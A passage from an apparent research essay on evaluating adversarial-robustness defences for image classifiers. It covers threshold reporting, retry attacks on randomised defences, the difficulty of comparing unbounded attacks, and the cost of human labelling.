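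5. Report accuracy and coverage on ordinary images at the same threshold.

The last step prevents a defender from reporting coverage at one threshold and attack results at another. Brown and colleagues' fixed minimum of 80% coverage makes defences easier to compare, but 80% might be far too low for a service that sends the other 20% to human reviewers.

Defences that make random choices need to be tested repeatedly on the same image. Suppose an image gets through 10% of the time. A single test will usually show it as blocked, but an attacker who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to this kind of attacker, is often unnecessary for robustness, and makes testing harder. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible.

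Results from different research groups will still be hard to compare. Rando and colleagues point out that when attacks have no bounds, researchers lack a common standard for which ones count. Their main examples are attacks on language models, where it is also hard to define success and to search for attacks automatically. Both are easier with image classifiers, because people can usually agree on an image's class and testers can still use gradients to search for attacks. But researchers still lack a limit on the attacker comparable to ε. They could agree on starting generators, a tuning method and a computing budget, and require every tester to repeat the tuning for each new defence. A fixed collection of attack images would be simpler to share, but defenders could fit their systems to it, as they could with the warm-up attacks.

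Human labelling would be a small part of the cost of testing. Fazlija and colleagues collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people, or about 98 each, in sessions they estimate took 18 minutes each. At the £9 an hour they suggest, each rating would cost less than 3p before platform fees. Five labels for each of 300 images would cost about £41, and repeating the check for 20 generators would cost about £830.
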